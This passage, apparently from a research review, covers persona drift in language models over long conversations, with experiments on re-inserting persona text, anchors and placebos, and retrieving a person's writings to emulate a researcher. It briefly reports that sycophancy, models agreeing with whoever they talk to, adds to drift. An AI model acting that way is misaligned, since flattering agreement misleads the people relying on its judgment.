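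The 2024 experiment showed only that attention decay and drift happen together. Li and colleagues hypothesized that the decay causes the drift, and *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* includes a causal experiment that supports this. But attention decay alone would leave a model with no persona, so it doesn't explain why the tested copy took on its partner's persona.

Their remedy, *split-softmax*, restores some of the prompt's weight. At every attention step it replaces the prompt's share of attention, π, with π^k, where k is between 0 and 1, and shrinks the other weights so that the total is still 1. With k = 0.5, a share of 4 percent becomes 20 percent. A smaller k has a stronger effect, and k = 1 changes nothing.

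Forcing attention onto the prompt makes a model somewhat worse at other things, so the team compared methods at equal losses on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Split-softmax kept the persona at least as stable as repeating the system prompt did, without using any of the context window. It did better early in the conversation, but repetition did better later, when a long run needs the help. Split-softmax also requires access to the model's internal computation, and it can only amplify what the persona text already contains.

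### What the model drifts toward

Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested much longer conversations. They had seven models, from small open ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash, play eight fictional characters, including Lestat, HAL 9000 and Michael Scott from *The Office*. Each conversation lasted more than 100 rounds. In persona-directed dialogues the user interviewed the character, and in goal-oriented ones the user asked for ordinary help, such as a shortbread recipe or a plan for a four-day trip to Lyon.

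The team cut off each conversation at ten evenly spaced points, from before the first round to after the last, and asked the model the same test questions at each point. A second language model graded the answers to most of these tests. It also graded every reply in the conversations for the character's knowledge, style, and staying in character.

In goal-oriented dialogues, these grades were significantly worse by round 7 and never recovered. In interviews, they became significantly worse only in the last rounds. Interview questions keep reminding the model who it is supposed to be, but the requests in goal-oriented dialogues do not. The difference between the two types of dialogue remained when the team compared dialogues with the same number of tokens. None of the conversations came close to filling a context window, so the persona description was always available to the model. A research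 run is much more like a goal-oriented dialogue than an interview, although a fixed list of unrelated requests is a poor approximation of 200 steps on one problem.

As the characters faded, the models became more like the plain model, meaning the same model with no persona. Their scores on a personality questionnaire moved from the character's toward the plain model's, more so in goal-oriented dialogues. They used 41 percent fewer of the word patterns that distinguished the character's answers from the plain model's after the full conversation than at the start. They also refused more of the harmful requests, as the plain model did, though for most users that is an improvement.

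Larger models lost less of their characters, although even the largest lost a significant amount. In *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents*, however, Choi, Hong and colleagues (2024) had pairs of agents discuss 36 personal questions and found that larger models changed more. But they assigned no persona in that comparison, so they were measuring how far a model moves from its usual manner. A large model may well be better both at holding an assigned character and at adapting to a partner.

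Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, measured the pull toward the default assistant more directly. They ran the same 100 scripted conversations, each 100 turns long, with a sarcastic persona, a cold persona and no persona, and a language model rated each reply on several 7-point scales. They then compared each sarcastic or cold reply with the same model's reply at the same point with no persona. The figures are the average distances, in points, between the ratings of these paired replies.

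| Model | Sarcastic, early | Sarcastic, late | Cold, early | Cold, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.78 | 1.16 | 2.71 | 1.96 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.84 | 1.12 | 2.61 | 2.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.80 | 3.65 | 2.97 | 2.51 |

All three models moved toward their own defaults, but Gemini stayed sarcastic almost to the end, so a long conversation doesn't always weaken a persona. On average across the models, the sarcastic persona moved 0.67 points closer to the default in conversations about entertainment and 1.55 points closer in those about money, medicine and mental health. The conversations had the same number of turns, so something about the default assistant must have contributed to the difference, perhaps its training to be gentle with people in trouble. Ko and Geiping, whose experiments are described below, cite work finding that long conversations can move models along an "Assistant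 Axis" in their activations.

The other participant in a conversation also contributes to drift. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) suggests that sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whoever is talking, adds to it. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) studied how models influence each other in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. They converted each reply into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers, so that they could plot a conversation as a path.

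When a model debated a copy of itself, the path ended in a region characteristic of that model, whatever the topic. Ko and Geiping call these regions *attractors*. Grok 4.1 became adversarial, while Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself. The regions also appeared when the copies had no sides to defend, and in the settings that Ko and Geiping repeated with new random draws, the paths ended in much the same places. Averaging several runs of one model would therefore cancel their random differences but not remove the drift they share.

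When two different models debated, they ended up 24 percent closer together on average than their separate attractors were. On a scale from 0 (a model's own end point) to 1 (its partner's), Claude Haiku moved 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano moved 0.67. Ko and Geiping also cite Anthropic's earlier finding that in more than 90 percent of its conversations with itself, Claude Opus 4 went from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols. Anthropic called this pattern a "spiritual bliss" attractor. The models in these debates weren't playing particular people, but emulations of Alice and Ben that run on the same model might both end up near that model's attractor if they talk to each other for long enough.

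### Drift as a balance of forces

If conversations settle somewhere, drift should stop growing at some point. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, propose an equation for this:

D(t+1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + η(t) − δ(t)

D(t) is the model's distance from a reference at turn t. The term g is the systematic change in that distance from one turn to the next, which may depend on the current distance. The term η is random noise, and δ is the effect of a correction such as a reminder. If g becomes negative when D is large, the distance settles around an equilibrium where the changes cancel on average.

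In an invented example, each turn adds 2 units of drift and removes a fifth of the accumulated distance. Without noise or reminders, the distance settles at 10, because a fifth of 10 is 2. One reminder that removes 5 units brings it down to 5, but three turns later it is back above 7. If the same reminder comes every fifth turn, it removes 1 unit per turn on average, and the average distance falls to 5 for as long as the reminders continue. So in this account, a single reminder reduces drift temporarily, and only regular reminders lower the level at which it settles.

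Dongre and colleagues tested the idea on small open models in conversations of about ten turns. In one task, the models rewrote a passage under fixed rules while the user pressed them to break the rules. In another, they played airline and shop customers with set goals. The researchers measured drift as the distance between each model's next-token probabilities and those of GPT-4.1, which was given the same conversation and the original goal. This distance fluctuated but did not keep growing. Reminding the simulated customers of their goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered their average distance by 6 to 12 percent.

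The evidence for a restoring force is weaker. The team estimated each equilibrium by checking whether the distance tended to fall after it was large. It did, but this would also happen if each turn were unrelated to the one before, because an unusually high value is normally followed by a lower one. Unrelated turns would give a slope of −1 in this analysis, and four of the six fitted slopes lie between −0.96 and −1.25. Another, −2.44, describes swings that grow from turn to turn instead of settling. Reminders also didn't always lower the estimated equilibrium, which rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for LLaMA-3.1-70B.

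The equation is still a useful way to think about anchors, provided that D measures distance from Alice, since distance from GPT-4.1 doesn't measure how faithful the emulation is to her. By that measure, an emulation that lacked the two-patch rule would settle at some distance from her however often it reread its description.

### Gradual decline, early shift or levelling off

Li and colleagues found a gradual decline, as did Reani and colleagues. *SEQUOR* (2026) reports that models followed even a single instruction less reliably at turn 50 than at turn 1. But *ContextEcho* (2026) found that drift appears early in long coding sessions.

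*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) describes the clearest case of a sudden change. A personal agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, began to refer to Paul as somebody else. The cause was a software fault that left the persona out of the system prompt after the first turn, although the earlier conversation remained in the context window. Fraile Navarro had first suspected the automated status checks that the agent had been answering for hours, but the failure never occurred in 46 attempts with the persona in the system prompt at every turn.

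When Fraile Navarro reproduced the fault, a single status check produced some kind of failure in 10 out of 10 sessions, and 15 checks did no more damage than one. When a lively conversation with a person replaced the status checks, the Paul persona persisted after the prompt was lost in 20 out of 20 sessions. The shift could also go unnoticed, since only one of 18 agents that had gone back to chatting normally still answered as Paul when asked who was speaking.

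Part of the disagreement may come from how studies measure drift. Most of the gradual curves are averages over many conversations, and if each conversation switched suddenly at a different moment, the average would still slope down smoothly. A process that levels off after 30 rounds looks like steady decline to someone who stops measuring at round 8. Fraile Navarro also removed the persona text altogether, whereas the other persona studies kept it while the conversation grew longer.

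The shape of drift affects when to anchor. Anchoring at regular intervals makes sense when the decline is gradual. If the character switches suddenly, someone has to notice and go back to the last good step, because the work done since then belongs to a different character. Drift that levels off is acceptable only if the character is still close to the original. Luz de Araujo and colleagues' characters were drifting toward the plain assistant, and an emulation of Alice that settled there would be stable but useless to anyone who wanted her judgment.

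## Repeating the persona text during a run

The simplest way to keep a simulated person faithful is to insert the persona text into the model's context again during the run. This needs no access to weights or activations, so it works with any model that accepts text. Whoever sets it up must decide what to insert, where and how often to insert it, and whether to keep it in the context afterwards.

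### Setting up the insert

| Insert | Invented example for Alice | What it adds to the window |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | "Remember that you are Alice, and carry on as she would." | Nothing about Alice, only a pointer back to the description |
| Full description | The whole persona text, word for word | A second copy, close to the current step |
| Writing samples | Two pages of her notes on an earlier project | New evidence about her, unless the prompt already had those pages |
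| Specific correction | "You have stopped numbering your objections. Start again." | Somebody's judgment of what the emulation is getting wrong |

The insert can go into the system prompt or into the conversation, usually as a user message. It can be added on a fixed schedule or only when a monitor detects drift. If every copy stays in the context, a 1,000-token description inserted every ten steps takes up 20,000 tokens by step 200. Removing each copy after one reply saves that space, but then the model generates only one reply with each copy in its context.

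### 1,200 conversations with a simulated student

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, September 2026) compared three of these inserts, leaving out writing samples. Four models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B) played a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. The persona had a high-intensity and a moderate-intensity version, which differed only in words such as "often" and "sometimes". DeepSeek also played the friend, who asked short, sympathetic questions.

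Each conversation had 28 turns, 14 from each side. After every fourth turn, the same four models acted as judges and rated the latest four turns on 18 items from a clinical ADHD questionnaire. The total runs from 0 to 54, and a higher score means more visible symptoms. The team withheld the persona description from the judges and averaged their scores.

There were six conditions, with 200 conversations in each:

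- The control group received no inserts.
- Two groups received an insert after turns 8, 16 and 24. One got the full persona text and the other a two-sentence reminder.
- Two groups received the same texts only when the score had moved about 4.3 points or more from its value at turn 4. The software checked this after every fourth turn from turn 8 to turn 24.
- The last group used the same trigger, but a monitor wrote a new correction each time. The monitor was a separate copy of DeepSeek. It received the persona text, the latest four turns, and a table comparing each item's current rating with its rating at turn 4. It then wrote two to four sentences telling the student what to change.

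Every insert applied to a single reply and then disappeared from the context.

| Condition | Mean score at turn 4 | Mean score at turn 28 | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inserts | 27.5 | 7.6 | |
| Reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Reminder, triggered | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona, triggered | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
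| Behaviour-specific correction, triggered | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

The last column covers only the decline after turn 8, because no insert could have an effect before then. Over that period the control group lost 2.39 points every four turns, and the group with specific corrections lost 0.32.

Every insert slowed the decline without stopping it. Even the students given specific corrections lost 7.7 points, but at 0.32 points per interval, they lost only about 1.6 of those after turn 8. Most of the loss came before the first correction, so starting earlier might have helped, though nobody tested that.

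The full persona text did somewhat better than the reminder overall, but the difference was no longer significant within each intensity. With the moderate persona, reminders were not significantly better than no inserts. A model may recover "often distracted" from a vague reminder more easily than "sometimes distracted".

### Fixed or triggered inserts

In this experiment, inserting text only when drift was measured made no significant difference to the rate of decline compared with inserting it on a schedule. The triggered groups also received more inserts, typically four full descriptions or five reminders, compared with three for the scheduled groups.

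Leins and colleagues suggest that a trigger acts too late because drift must build up before it crosses the threshold. Their threshold was also so easy to cross that inserts were rarely skipped. A stricter threshold might work better, so the result applies only to this trigger rule.

Monitoring seems to have been more useful for deciding what to insert. But the specific corrections differed from the other inserts in several ways, because the monitor wrote new text for each situation, with access to the latest events in the conversation and the item scores. The team never tried these corrections on a fixed schedule. The monitor also used the same 18 items that the judges scored, so the students may have displayed more of the questionnaire's symptoms without becoming more convincing.

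For an emulated researcher, the hard part of triggering a repeat of the persona text is finding something worth monitoring. It is easy to check whether Alice's objections are numbered, but the emulation never stopped numbering them. A monitor would have needed her two-patch rule to catch the sixth patch, and anyone who could give the monitor that rule could have put it in the prompt instead. Until there is a good measure of her judgment, I would repeat the text on a fixed schedule.

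### How long an insert lasts

The effect of these inserts wore off within a few turns. On the fixed schedule, the average score rose by 0.82 points over four-turn intervals that contained a full-persona insert and fell by 5.19 over those that didn't. With the reminder, it fell by 0.55 over intervals with an insert and by 4.77 over those without. This comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the intervals without an insert include the steep drop before turn 8.

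A follow-up with another 400 conversations gives cleaner evidence. It used five inserts, one after every fourth turn from turn 8 to turn 24. By turn 24, only these students had received an insert in the previous four turns, and those given the full persona scored 4.6 points higher than the students on the three-insert schedule. Both groups then received an insert after turn 24, and at turn 28 they were only 0.3 points apart, so the two extra inserts had almost no lasting effect. For students given reminders, the difference shrank from 3.4 points to 1.3.

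Dongre and colleagues, whose reminders Leins and colleagues adapted, had seen something similar in their simulated customers. Divergence usually fell right after a reminder but in some cases grew again later.

In a short conversation, a single instruction may work as well as repeated ones. Liu, Zheng and colleagues, in *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, tried to stop assistants from endorsing users' unfounded beliefs over 12 turns. Repeated grounding and a single instruction about the assistant's role both lowered endorsement, with no detected difference between them. However, the study had only nine simulated users and examined assistant safety rather than imitation of a person.

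### A steady score for a student who doesn't exist

The student in these conversations is invented, so there was no real person to compare the simulation with. The study instead measures how far each conversation moves from its own beginning. If 27 points was too high for the student described, the inserts helped preserve the mistake. Leins and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that "stability is not validity".

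The decline may not all be drift, either. A real student might describe the lost homework and the missed deadline in the first few minutes and then talk about lunch. A judge would count fewer symptoms in the later turns, although the student hadn't changed. A simulation that kept mentioning symptoms until turn 28 would then be less faithful than one that didn't. Rating real students' conversations with the same questionnaire would show how much their scores fall, but the study has no such data.

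The experiment therefore shows that inserts make a persona more consistent over 28 turns, but it can't show that they make it more faithful to any real person. The full persona text also names the symptoms that the judges count, so repeating it was likely to raise the score regardless of its other effects.

### Questions asked on a copy of the run

*ContextEcho*, which Ding, Yu and colleagues first published in May 2026 and later extended, tests much longer runs. It uses 57 real sessions, mostly programming, between people and the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. The agents had no assigned persona, so the character that might drift was the default assistant.

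The team measured it with a method that would also suit emulations:

1. Copy the context as it stood at some point in the session.
2. Add a question to the copy, for example what the model's favourite programming language is.
3. Have another model rate the answer from 0 to 3 for how much it sounds like the default assistant. Saying that it has no personal preferences scores 3, and simply choosing Python scores 0.
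4. Discard the copy, so that the question cannot influence the session.

The same model also answers the question after meaningless filler text with the same length and turn structure as the real session. The drift gap is the score after the filler minus the score after the real session.

The team tested 23 models on one session of 9,643 steps, and 17 had a gap of at least 0.3 points. The gap often appeared almost immediately. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 0.68 at step 1, and Sonnet 4.6's grew from almost nothing at step 5 to 0.68 by step 25. Opus 4.1, however, showed no clear gap in the first 1,500 steps. Across all 57 sessions, the gap was present at the first point measured and shrank slightly afterwards.

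The gap was about the same with shuffled text from the session or text from an unrelated one, so it did not depend on the particular session. This looks more like a model answering differently as soon as its context contains real work than like gradual drift over a long run. All 23 models also read a transcript that Claude had produced, so most of them may have partly picked up another model's style.

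In six models that drifted, the average gap was 0.61 on questions about the model's own tastes and experience in coding, but only 0.09 on questions such as "Who are you?" An emulation that still gives its name as Alice at step 200 has therefore provided only weak evidence that it remains faithful.

Coding agents also *compact* their context, automatically replacing older text with a summary when the window fills up. This had no measurable effect on drift. Over 169 compactions the gap changed by −0.03 points on average, within the ±0.08 range that the team had set in advance as no real change. In an emulation, the summary may also leave out part of the persona, so the persona text should be kept out of the text being summarised.

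### The 78-token anchor and its placebos

The team inserted two exchanges, totaling about 78 tokens, to bring back the assistant's usual manner, and left them in the context. The first described the model as an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, continuity between sessions or opinions about the user. The second was a request for a bare one-line computer command, with an example.

They compared this anchor with placebos, which were exchanges in the same format that contained nothing about who the model was, such as a request for bare unit conversions. The scores below come from ten sessions with Claude Sonnet 5.

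| Insert | Mean assistant score (0–3) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.54 |
| Placebo: headings for notes | 1.90 |
| Placebo: unit conversions | 2.00 |
| Placebo: numbered lists | 2.16 |
| The 78-token anchor | 2.91 |
| The anchor's instructions given twice, without the example | 2.99 |

The anchor raised the score by 1.37 points, and the placebos raised it by 0.36 to 0.62. So between a quarter and nearly half of the improvement came from interrupting the session with any brief, orderly exchange, and the rest depended on the anchor's content.

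Output format gave a different result. The team asked for answers in four strict formats that the anchor had never mentioned, such as a table with exact column headings. The model complied 82.1 percent of the time with no insert, 90.2 percent with the anchor and 89.4 percent with the placebo, which was about converting kilometres to metres. Since the placebo worked about as well as the anchor, the improvement can't be attributed to reminding the model who it is.

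Experiments on emulated researchers could easily make this mistake. If someone inserts Alice's notes at step 200 and the emulation drops its patched explanation, any carefully written page might have been enough to interrupt the patching. The experiment therefore needs a placebo page on an unrelated subject as well as the wrong-person control with Ben's notes.

Unlike the inserts for the simulated student, the anchor showed no sign of fading about 100 messages later. This is probably partly because it stayed in the context, but its wording must matter too, since a restatement of the session's original goal also stayed there and its effect faded. Position may also matter. On four Claude models, the anchor scored 0.15 to 0.43 points higher than the same identity reminder placed in the system prompt, although the anchor also had the advantage of its example.

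The 2.91 is not a reliable sign that the original character had returned, partly because the model can answer by applying what it has just read. The anchor tells the model that it has no aesthetic preferences, and the questions then ask for its favourite language and what kind of code it finds most beautiful.

Second, the anchor overshoots. Opus 4.1 scored 0.88 after the filler text and 0.93 after the real session, so it had no drift to correct, but it scored 2.77 with the anchor. Sonnet 4.5 went from 1.47 after filler to 3.00 with the anchor. If the filler score represents how these models normally answer, the anchor made both more like a textbook assistant than they normally are. A similar anchor for Alice might produce numbered objections to everything, including points she would have let pass.

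### Judges who disagree about whether there was drift

Whether the 57 sessions show drift on average depends on which model judges them. The main judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave a mean gap of 0.165 points. With judges from four other model families added, the means ranged from −0.116 to 0.166. The mean across all five judges was 0.037, and the average of the Claude and GPT judges could not be distinguished from zero.

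The judges agreed better about which models drift most. All five put Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 above Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. In tests added in September 2026, the main judge found a gap of 1.20 points for Opus 5 and almost none for GPT-6. The judges' small disagreements over the average can't explain a difference that large. The comparison between models is therefore more trustworthy than any single figure for drift.

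The four judges of the simulated students agreed very closely with one another. Counting symptoms is probably easier than judging a manner of speaking. But the judges were the same four models that played the students, and nobody compared their ratings with human observers' ratings. Deciding whether Alice would have made a research decision is harder than either task, and I would not trust a model judge with it unless its verdicts had first been compared with hers.

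### When the run rewrites its own persona

Some systems revise the persona text as they go instead of repeating it unchanged. *AI YOU Town* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype for digital twins of its users. Every ten turns, a separate model rewrites the persona text using the previous version, the recent dialogue and any fixed limits on the twin's traits. The new version keeps the stable traits and adds beliefs, preferences and commitments that the twin has recently expressed.

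The published test of this mechanism used eight fictional characters in conversations of 100 turns. A model judge gave characters whose persona text was refreshed 4.48 out of 5 for staying true to their roles, compared with 3.61 for characters that had only the original prompt. Part of the improvement may come from having less old text in the window, because the refreshed characters had only the persona text and recent dialogue, while the others kept the whole conversation. In a seven-player game of Werewolf, refreshing kept personality scores closer to their targets for three of the four models tested and made no real difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

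This method can make an emulation's mistakes part of the persona, which is a serious weakness. Suppose that at step 70 Alice's emulation says, unlike Alice, that a good explanation usually needs a few patches. The rewriting model records this as one of her views, and every later refresh repeats it. A judge who compares the emulation with the current persona text will miss the error because the two match. It would be safer to keep the description of Alice fixed and store the state of the project in a separate file.

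Labelling who said what in a conversation can also reduce drift, without repeating the persona text. In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) had pairs of models talk to each other and relabelled the history for each model to mark which lines were its own and which were its partner's. On average this reduced drift in all three models they tested, and human reviewers no longer found cases of one model echoing the other. They measured drift as distance from the model's own first answers, so this is another result about consistency. Labels are easy to add, though, and may be useful in a research run, which mixes the emulation's own notes with much text from files and tools.

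### A description or samples of writing

A description can only include what its author noticed. Writing samples may contain more, but the model has to infer what matters. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that supplied the description or samples once, at the start.

Fawaz, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions*, turned real people's survey answers about privacy into short written personas. They tested each persona on answers the person had already given and revised it until it predicted them well. On held-out questions, the personas did about as well as the raw answers while using 80 to 95 percent fewer tokens. The personas also outperformed a model given no information about the person by 6 to 17 percentage points.

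By contrast, the short paragraphs that Park and colleagues' participants wrote about themselves were almost no help. The surveys were different, so the results aren't directly comparable. But Fawaz and colleagues built their descriptions from people's actual decisions and tested them before use, which seems a likely reason for the difference. A description of Alice should also be checked against decisions she has already made, and revised where it predicts the wrong one.

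In *Personality Latents*, Cho and Cheong (2026) more directly compared descriptions of people with samples of their writing. For each of 360 real people, they gave a small model either five of the person's posts, a summary of ten posts, or a list of personality traits. The model then answered everyday questions, and they tested whether a classifier trained on human writing could infer the person's documented personality from the answers.

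None of the three prompts was consistently best. On one dataset, the trait list did best with neutral questions, but the posts and the trait list did about equally well with interview questions. On the other two datasets, the signal was weak for every method. The trait lists also had an advantage because they came from the same classifiers that scored the answers. This test measures whether the text sounds like someone with the right personality, which is closer to surface consistency than to fidelity. A larger model might also learn more from the posts.

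For an emulated researcher, I would combine a tested description with a few writing samples that record decisions. Published papers are probably the wrong samples, because they present the explanation that survived and rarely mention the ones the author dropped. Alice's working notes might show her giving up on an idea after patching it twice, even if she has never stated that rule. I would use retrieval to choose the passage that fits the current step.

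### The experiment that is missing

No published study appears to have re-inserted a real person's writing during a long run and scored the emulation against that person's held-out answers. The closest experiments supply the material once and test single answers. *TwinVoice* (2025) puts a social media user's posting history in the prompt and asks for a reply to a new message. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) predicts held-out survey answers from a person's background, with or without a profile based on earlier answers.

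The copying method in *ContextEcho* makes the missing experiment practical. Someone could copy the context of Alice's emulation four times at step 200. The first copy would get pages from her notes, the second would get similar pages from Ben's, the third would get unrelated text of the same length, and the fourth would get nothing. Each would then answer questions about the project that Alice has answered in private. If the copy with her notes agreed with her most often, re-insertion would have improved fidelity, and comparison with the other copies would show how much of the gain came from the topic or the interruption. Repeating the questions at step 220 would show whether the gain lasts.

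A fifth emulation should start fresh, with the same persona text and a neutral account of the project so far. Its answers would show roughly how well the persona text works when a long run hasn't weakened its effect.

### What repetition can restore

Repeating a text gives the model better access to information it was already given. This helps if the text has lost influence as the context grew, which attention decay would cause. It helps even more if the text has dropped out of the context window, as it did for Fraile Navarro's agent Paul.

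But repeating the persona text can't add what the text leaves out. If a fresh emulation with the same description would also go on to a sixth patch, repeating that description, however often, won't make the old one stop.

Repeating the description also doesn't undo work the emulation has already done. Suppose the description does contain the two-patch rule, but the rule had lost its influence by step 120, when the emulation added a third patch. A reminder at step 200 puts the rule back in view, but by then the explanation has five patches and is in the context as an accepted result. The emulation may apply the rule only to the next explanation and keep building on this one. The inserted text should therefore include an instruction to check recent decisions against the description. If a decision fails the check, the run should go back to the step before that decision.

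## Retrieving passages from the person's written work

Retrieval can supply details that a persona description leaves out, if the person wrote them down. Software searches the person's writings at every step and inserts passages from them into the context window. The passages can therefore change with the task, and most of the writings can stay outside the window.

### From a question to a passage

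Nearly all retrieval systems follow the same steps:

1. Software splits the corpus into chunks, such as 500 tokens of text or one interview question with its answer.
2. An embedding model, usually much smaller than the model that writes the answers, turns each chunk into a vector (a long list of numbers). Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions.
3. The same embedding model turns the current question into a vector, and the software compares it with the vector of every chunk.
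4. The software inserts the *k* closest chunks into the context window with the question.
5. The language model writes its answer with those chunks in view.

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles:

sim(q, c) = (q · c) / (‖q‖ ‖c‖)

If all the vectors have length 1, the similarity is the sum of the products of matching entries. A question at (0.6, 0.8) has a similarity of 0.96 with a chunk at (0.8, 0.6), and 0.6 with a chunk at (1, 0). Real vectors have many more entries. *InterviewSim* (Li, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, 2026) used vectors with 1,536 entries, and searching about 1,000 old interview questions for the ones most like a new question took 0.1 to 0.2 seconds.

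Embeddings often miss exact terms that matter in research, such as acronyms and model names. *MirrorMind*, the system that builds a memory from a scientist's publications, therefore also runs a keyword search and merges the two rankings. A search may also return a view that the scientist gave up years ago. To reduce this risk, *MirrorMind* first searches summaries of each period of the scientist's career, then uses the best match to rewrite the query before it looks for passages.

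### Two searches of Alice's notes

Suppose Alice's corpus contains these three invented passages:

- Working notes: "The sorting explanation needs a second exception. Scrap it and go back to the raw activations."
- A published paper: "Patching the carry neurons restored the correct sum in nine cases out of ten."
- A talk: "Plot the errors before you average them."

In the paper, patching means replacing some of a network's activations with those from another input to see what changes.

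The table gives invented similarities for two queries that the emulation might write at step 200.

| Query | Notes | Paper | Talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| My explanation needs another exception. Should I keep it? | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Which patch to the carry-neuron explanation covers the remaining errors? | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.40 |

The first query finds the notes. They are about a different network but record Alice making the same kind of decision, which gives the emulation a reason to drop its explanation.

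The second query finds the paper, which uses the same terms but addresses a different problem. The emulation cites the nine cases out of ten as support and adds its sixth patch. Alice wouldn't do this, but a reader would probably find the emulation more convincing than before because it quotes her published work.

Both queries describe the same moment in the run. The first treats dropping the explanation as an option, and an emulation that has drifted is unlikely to write that query. Retrieval therefore works worst when the emulation most needs an anchor. One remedy would be to search with the current step and also, at intervals, with standing questions such as "When does Alice give up on an explanation?" The systems described below all base their searches on the current question or conversation.

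### Fourteen autobiographies cut in half

Gulaya (2026), in *Beyond Recall*, compared several ways of giving a model someone's writings. The subjects were 14 authors of autobiographies, from Saint Augustine to Zitkala-Ša, a Yankton Dakota writer of the early twentieth century. Gulaya split each book in half. The first half supplied the material, and the second supplied 39 questions about how the author responded to particular situations. Claude Haiku 4.5 predicted the responses. The main panel of judges, three Claude models (including Haiku itself) and two GPT models, compared each prediction with what the author had written and scored it from 1 to 5:

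- 1: a refusal, or an answer about something else
- 2: a wrong prediction
- 3: the right area but the wrong outcome
- 4: the right general direction
- 5: the specific outcome

One kind of material was a *behavioral specification*, a summary of about 7,000 tokens that describes how the person tends to reason. A chain of language models writes it by extracting facts from the text and then looking for patterns in them. The specification for Mary Seacole, a Jamaican nurse who served in the Crimean War, included a pattern labelled "Proximate Obligation".

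Nine of the authors were little known to Haiku, in that its predictions averaged 2.0 or less without any material. Their results were:

| Material | Approximate tokens | Mean score | Gain over no context |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.55 | |
| Specification | 7,000 | 2.23 | +0.68 |
| All extracted facts | 10,000 | 2.35 | +0.80 |
| Facts and specification | 17,000 | 2.44 | +0.89 |
| Whole first half of the book | 163,000 | 2.46 | +0.91 |
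| First half and specification (eight authors) | 170,000 | 2.59 | +1.07 |

The specification gave about three quarters of the gain from the whole text at about one twenty-fifth of the length, which helps in a long run, where space in the context window is limited. But even the highest average score, 2.59, falls between the score for a wrong prediction and the score for a prediction with the right area but the wrong outcome.

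Some of the gain also came from the model guessing where it had previously refused or hedged. Without context, 41.2 percent of its answers contained a refusal or hedge, compared with 0.4 percent when it had the facts and the specification. A refusal scores 1 and a wrong prediction scores 2, so replacing a refusal with a wrong prediction gains a point. However, Gulaya notes that the judges sometimes mistakenly gave refusals a 2 or 3, which raised the scores without context and made the gains look smaller.

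The result has several other limitations. Gulaya develops Base Layer, the software that generated the specifications. Language models wrote the questions, answered them and judged the answers, and no human judges checked the scores. Both halves of an autobiography come from one narrator shaping one life story, so the second half is probably easier to predict from the first than a new research problem is from old papers.

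The gains also shrank as the model's prior knowledge of the person grew. For Olaudah Equiano and Zitkala-Ša, whom the model knew better, the specification lowered the average score by 0.31 points. For Benjamin Franklin, whom Gulaya tested separately, the score fell from 3.77 to 3.37. A model may also know a widely published researcher well enough for this to happen. Gu and colleagues' benchmark fits this pattern, since supplying a researcher's own papers worked no better than supplying none, although the tasks were very different.

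### Summaries of reasoning or the person's own words

A specification is meant to work where retrieval fails, by stating the pattern that connects two situations with no vocabulary in common. For example, Gulaya asks what Philip Gilbert Hamerton, a British writer, did when he found after years of study that he couldn't follow spoken French. The answer is that he started learning French over again.

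When the model was given the whole first half of the autobiography, it replied that the book didn't mention the problem, and scored 1.4. When it was also given the specification, it scored 4.2. It connected the question to an episode in which Hamerton falsely claimed he could swim, was humiliated, and then learned to swim properly. The model had the swimming story in its context both times, but used it only when the specification described the habit behind it. A search for passages about French would probably have missed the story, just as the emulation's search missed Alice's note about sorting.

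Such cases were rare. Adding the specification to the whole text raised the score by two or more levels on 2.4 percent of questions. The average gain across 13 authors was only 0.03 points. Adding it to the extracted facts raised the score by an average of 0.08 points across all 14 authors.

When the model received only the specification or only the original text, it usually did better with the text. For the nine little-known authors, the text beat the specification on 53 percent of questions and lost on about 31 percent, with ties on the rest. Hamerton was the exception, scoring 2.63 with the specification and 2.27 with the text, perhaps because his text was the shortest in the study at 25,000 words. Georg Ebers, a German Egyptologist, scored 1.54 with the specification and 2.18 with the text. The specification reduced his childhood to principles, while the text described his fights with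 working-class boys and the teachers he admired.

A summary of Alice's reasoning patterns seems most useful as a guide to searching her written work. If it lists a distrust of explanations with several exceptions, the software can look for passages in which she abandoned such an explanation. The emulation can then check the summary against those passages, since the language model that wrote it may have made a mistake.

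### Giving the model someone else's specification

Gulaya tested whether the gains depended on whose specification the model received by running a wrong-person control on 13 of the authors. The 13 include the better-known authors, so the gain from the correct specification is smaller than it is for the nine.

| Specification | Change from no context |
|---|---|
| The author's own | +0.35 |
| Another author's, chosen at random | +0.15 |
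| Another author's, chosen to be distant in culture and period | −0.25 |

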